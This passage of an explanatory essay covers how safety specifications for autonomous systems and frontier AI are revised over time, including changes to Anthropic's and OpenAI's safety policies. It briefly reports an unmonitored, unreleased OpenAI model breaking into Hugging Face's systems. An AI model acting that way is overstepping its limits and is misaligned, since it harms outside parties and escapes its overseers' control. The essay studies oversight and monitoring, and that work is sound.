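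A second perception system can help if it differs enough from the first. If each fails once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million uses. But some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. If the second system fails in 1 percent of the cases where the first does, they will fail together once in a million uses, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to show that the failures are independent.

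Different parts of a system may also rely on different versions of the same assumption. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) warns that planners, simulators, monitors and safety cases may each treat uncertainty or acceptable risk differently. For example, a safety case might assume that the car can see 100 metres ahead, while its monitor raises an alarm only when visibility drops below 80 metres. At 90 metres, the safety case's guarantee no longer applies, but the monitor does not raise an alarm.

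### Guarantees that expire

A guarantee for a system's whole life has to allow for everything that might change in that time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a guarantee with an expiry date instead. The system stops or enters a safe mode if nobody has verified it again by then. A shorter period also makes the proof easier, because the verifier has fewer future steps to consider. They mention AI chips with a provable time limit.

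The discount for errors in the world model, which cut confidence in a 1,000-step proof to about 37 percent, also illustrates how much an expiry date can help. The table applies the discount to shorter proofs as well, and its last column uses a tenth of the error rate.

| Steps covered | Confidence at an error rate of 0.001 | Confidence at an error rate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
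| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% |

If nobody learns anything at the renewals, dividing 1,000 steps into ten guarantees of 100 steps leaves the chance that all ten hold at 37 percent, even though each guarantee looks much better on its own. The expiry date helps only if it leads people to find errors. If monitoring and renewal caught nine out of ten errors in time for a working fallback to take over, the right-hand column would apply and confidence over 1,000 steps would be about 90 percent.

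Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach based on testing. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. If careful design and analysis have made the engineers 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, the same test can support a prediction about ten times as long. Ten thousand hours of testing could then justify 100,000 hours of operation, perhaps a small fleet's first year. Success in that year is evidence for the next, when the fleet may be larger.

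Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that exposing them is ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable. The method also assumes that next year will resemble this one, so it gives little protection against a sudden change on the roads.

An expiry date makes a system stop unless someone finds a reason to continue, whereas normally it keeps running until someone finds a reason to stop it. That is an advantage, but a hospital can't let its ventilators stop because a date has passed, and a company that loses money while a system is idle will be tempted to make renewal a formality.

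### Checking assumptions in service

Many assumptions concern organisations and people, so sensors in the machine cannot check them. In 2015, Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, proposed that organisations base their leading indicators (early warning signs) on the assumptions behind their safety analysis. For each assumption, they would decide how to keep it true, how to prepare for its failure, and which future events should prompt a review.

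For the Boeing 737 MAX, one such assumption was that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within 4 seconds. As an indicator, Boeing could have timed pilots' reactions in a simulator with all the alarms sounding, and reopened its safety assessment if many took longer. Leveson supports the method mainly with reasoning and past accidents, which don't show how many accidents it would prevent. The method also depends on someone recognising the assumption.

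UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires something similar, called safety performance indicators. Each indicator sets a threshold for a claim in the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. For example, the claim that a car won't hit pedestrians may depend on the claim that it stays at least a metre away from them. Engineers can count how often the car comes closer than that, so they don't have to wait for a collision.

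Suppose the safety case allows one such close pass in every 10,000. If a fleet passes pedestrians 100,000 times, engineers should expect at most about 10 close passes. A fleet that meets the limit would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of 25 or more. If engineers find 25 and most came from one car, its sensors may be dirty. If they are spread across the fleet, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. Engineers still can't tell from the count whether a metre is far enough.

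ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. Engineers try to make the known unsafe scenarios safe, and use testing and driving to find the unknown unsafe ones. Pulling over with a person underneath the vehicle became a known unsafe scenario after the Cruise crash.

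Engineers can estimate how often unknown unsafe scenarios occur, even though they can't count them. If cars drive 3 million kilometres without encountering a new unsafe scenario, engineers can be 95 percent confident that new ones occur less than about once per million kilometres on similar roads. This estimate doesn't limit how bad the next one might be. Bloomfield and Rushby note critics' complaint that such test programmes are often massive but incomplete.

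Engineers can also link these indicators to the safety case, so that a bad result lowers confidence in a particular claim while the system is in use. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed doing this for the most advanced AI models. A safety case might claim, for example, that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. If users later find a tool that makes the model much better at hacking, the developers would have to reassess that claim and everything that depends on it.

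The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical AI submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might use scans from new hospitals to retrain a program that detects tumours, as long as the program misses no more tumours than before on a fixed set of test scans. Such a plan would not cover using the program to choose a treatment.

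A plan like this lets a device adapt quickly while the FDA controls how far it can change. But the manufacturer and the FDA have to foresee which changes will be useful and choose good tests. If the test scans no longer resemble scans of the hospital's current patients, an update can pass the tests and still make the device worse. Authorisation alone is therefore weak evidence that later updates will be safe.

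The best evidence for revising systems in service probably comes from aviation. Airlines and manufacturers must report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying. Commercial aviation's safety record is consistent with this, but aircraft designs stay in service for decades, while an AI company may replace a model before learning much from its mistakes.

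### Does the problem return?

A rule for revising a specification is also a specification, so it can be incomplete or become outdated too. Suppose a company promises to review its safety rules every six months, or sooner if an indicator crosses its limit. Six months may be too long, the company may have forgotten an important indicator, and a good indicator may stop working. A rule for reviewing the review rule could have the same faults, and so could any further rule.

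Anthropic has already made a small revision during use to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. According to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one set of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may well have been an improvement, but it also leaves more time for a dangerous ability to go unnoticed.

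The same problem applies to review rules, though it is usually easier to manage. A review rule can be much shorter than the specification it governs, and it may stay valid longer. "Stop unless an independent engineer has tested the brakes this year" makes sense for many kinds of car. Suppose a detailed specification has a 20 percent chance each year of going out of date, and a review rule has a 2 percent chance. After ten years without revision, the specification has an 11 percent chance of still being valid, and the review rule has an 82 percent chance.

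But a mistake in the review rule may be harder to correct. If a company reviews its robots only after a complaint, and people frightened by the robots don't complain, the rule will never prompt the company to look for other evidence. Adding more rules can't remove this risk entirely, because at some point the system depends on people noticing a problem their rules don't cover and having the authority to act. A proof can cover the period between two reviews, and perhaps the mechanism that stops the machine when a review is overdue, but it can't guarantee that the reviewers will decide well.

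### When the first failure is the last

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat recovery after failure as an important strategy for new technologies, but not for systems whose failure would be irreversible or catastrophic for society. For those systems, they suggest using the same methods to detect near misses and other early warnings.

How much learning from incidents helps depends on whether warnings come first. Suppose a type of failure causes 30 near misses for every disaster. The chance that its first occurrence is a disaster is then 1 in 31, or about 3 percent. With 300 near misses per disaster, the chance is about 0.3 percent. If the failure gives no warning, the chance is 100 percent, and learning from incidents cannot prevent the first disaster.

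A near miss is also useful only if people recognise it as a warning and somebody has the power to stop the system before the next event. A crew survived an MCAS malfunction on a 737 MAX the day before the first crash. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, more than four months after the first.

To guard against the worst failures, engineers therefore need to set limits in advance and relax them only as evidence accumulates. For example, they could test an AI system on a computer with no internet connection before letting it use a network. But evidence from one stage may not apply to the next, because the system can do things on a network that it couldn't do offline.

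### How AI companies changed their thresholds

A company can also revise a rule because it has become inconvenient. AI companies are a useful test of this because several have published thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards they would need once a model crossed them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold.

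Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. It is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026. The table shows some of the changes in Anthropic's revision log. ASL-3 is the set of safeguards that Anthropic first activated in May 2025, mainly to stop people from stealing its models or using them to make weapons.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
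|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping states with moderate resources to develop weapons, and split the threshold for AI research in two | Clarifies when safeguards beyond ASL-3 are necessary |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | A "minor revision" |
| February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy | Some parts had not worked as intended |
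| April 2026 | Defined the threshold for AI research as doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Tracks the danger more closely |

Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. The revision may have been small in practice, since the policy had already excluded some insiders working for states, but theft by an insider was no less harmful after the change.

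The rewrite in February 2026 removed the commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds were ambiguous in practice, because passing most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge did not prove that a model was dangerous. Second, governments had shown little interest in regulating AI safety. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

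Anthropic's new policy also now requires it to publish a list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, and in some cases to let outside experts review the report. The policy therefore restricts the company's actions less than the old one did but requires more disclosure.

Critics objected to how the commitment had changed as well as to the result. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had meant to follow the policy only when its competitors adopted similar ones, it could have written that condition into the policy from the start. TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments.

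OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks, but it also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. This is more transparent than dropping a requirement without notice, but one careless company can still lead others to lower their standards.

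OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in, and that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent computing overhead.

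Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold, which was OpenAI's strictest. The company was rewriting its rules at the same time. The breach was a good reason to tighten them, but Astra's commercial value was a reason to loosen them. The timing alone doesn't show which reason had more influence.

### Telling a correction from a relaxation

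If a revised failure set contains every state in the old one, the revision has only added prohibitions. If it omits some of those states, someone should have to show that people no longer regard them as failures, or never did. Removing prohibitions should require more evidence than adding them, although adding them isn't always safer, as the limit on hard braking showed.

To tell a correction from a relaxation, it also helps to ask whether the reason for the change would still apply if following the old rule were no burden. The hotel from the 1950s should drop its rule against unmarried couples even if enforcing it is no burden, because people no longer want the rule, so dropping it is a correction. A company that drops a rule because a competitor ignores it is relaxing the rule, since it would presumably have kept the rule if following it were no burden.

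By this test, the February 2026 rewrite was partly a correction and partly a relaxation. Ambiguous thresholds would be a problem however easy or hard they were to follow, whereas competition and the difficulty of acting alone are reasons to relax a rule. Relaxing it may still be justified, since a cautious company that stops alone might leave only less cautious ones in the field. But a company making this argument should state openly that it is accepting more risk, because people may otherwise think the old rule was a mistake.

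Clarifications are harder to classify. Researchers' productivity would probably double before the pace of AI progress does, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic therefore probably made the threshold harder to reach in April 2026 when it chose the pace of progress as the test instead of productivity. Anthropic maintains that this didn't significantly change the policy, which is true if the company had always meant the stricter test, but outsiders can't easily check that.

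A clear definition didn't settle when Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed part of that report with access to private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

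Five days after that review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible when waiting for proof could be dangerous, but it also gives a company more discretion because forecasts are easier to dispute than test results.

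Outside review helps because the people who benefit from a looser rule shouldn't be the only ones to judge the evidence for it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's decisions, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders oversees the framework and makes recommendations. Both companies still write their own thresholds. In aviation and medicine, a manufacturer needs a regulator's agreement to make important changes, although regulators can also miss what has changed, as happened with the 737 MAX.

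Readers can more easily notice that a safety rule has been loosened if the old text is kept. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of most policy changes, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially modified. A company could also apply the old and new thresholds side by side for a year and publish every case where they lead to different decisions. Reviewers could then examine any decision to allow a model that the old threshold would have stopped, instead of arguing about the wording.

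*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause nine months earlier, and its policy allowed the pause but did not require it. A company can therefore be more cautious than its written rules require. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and outsiders have no agreed test for deciding when it should end.
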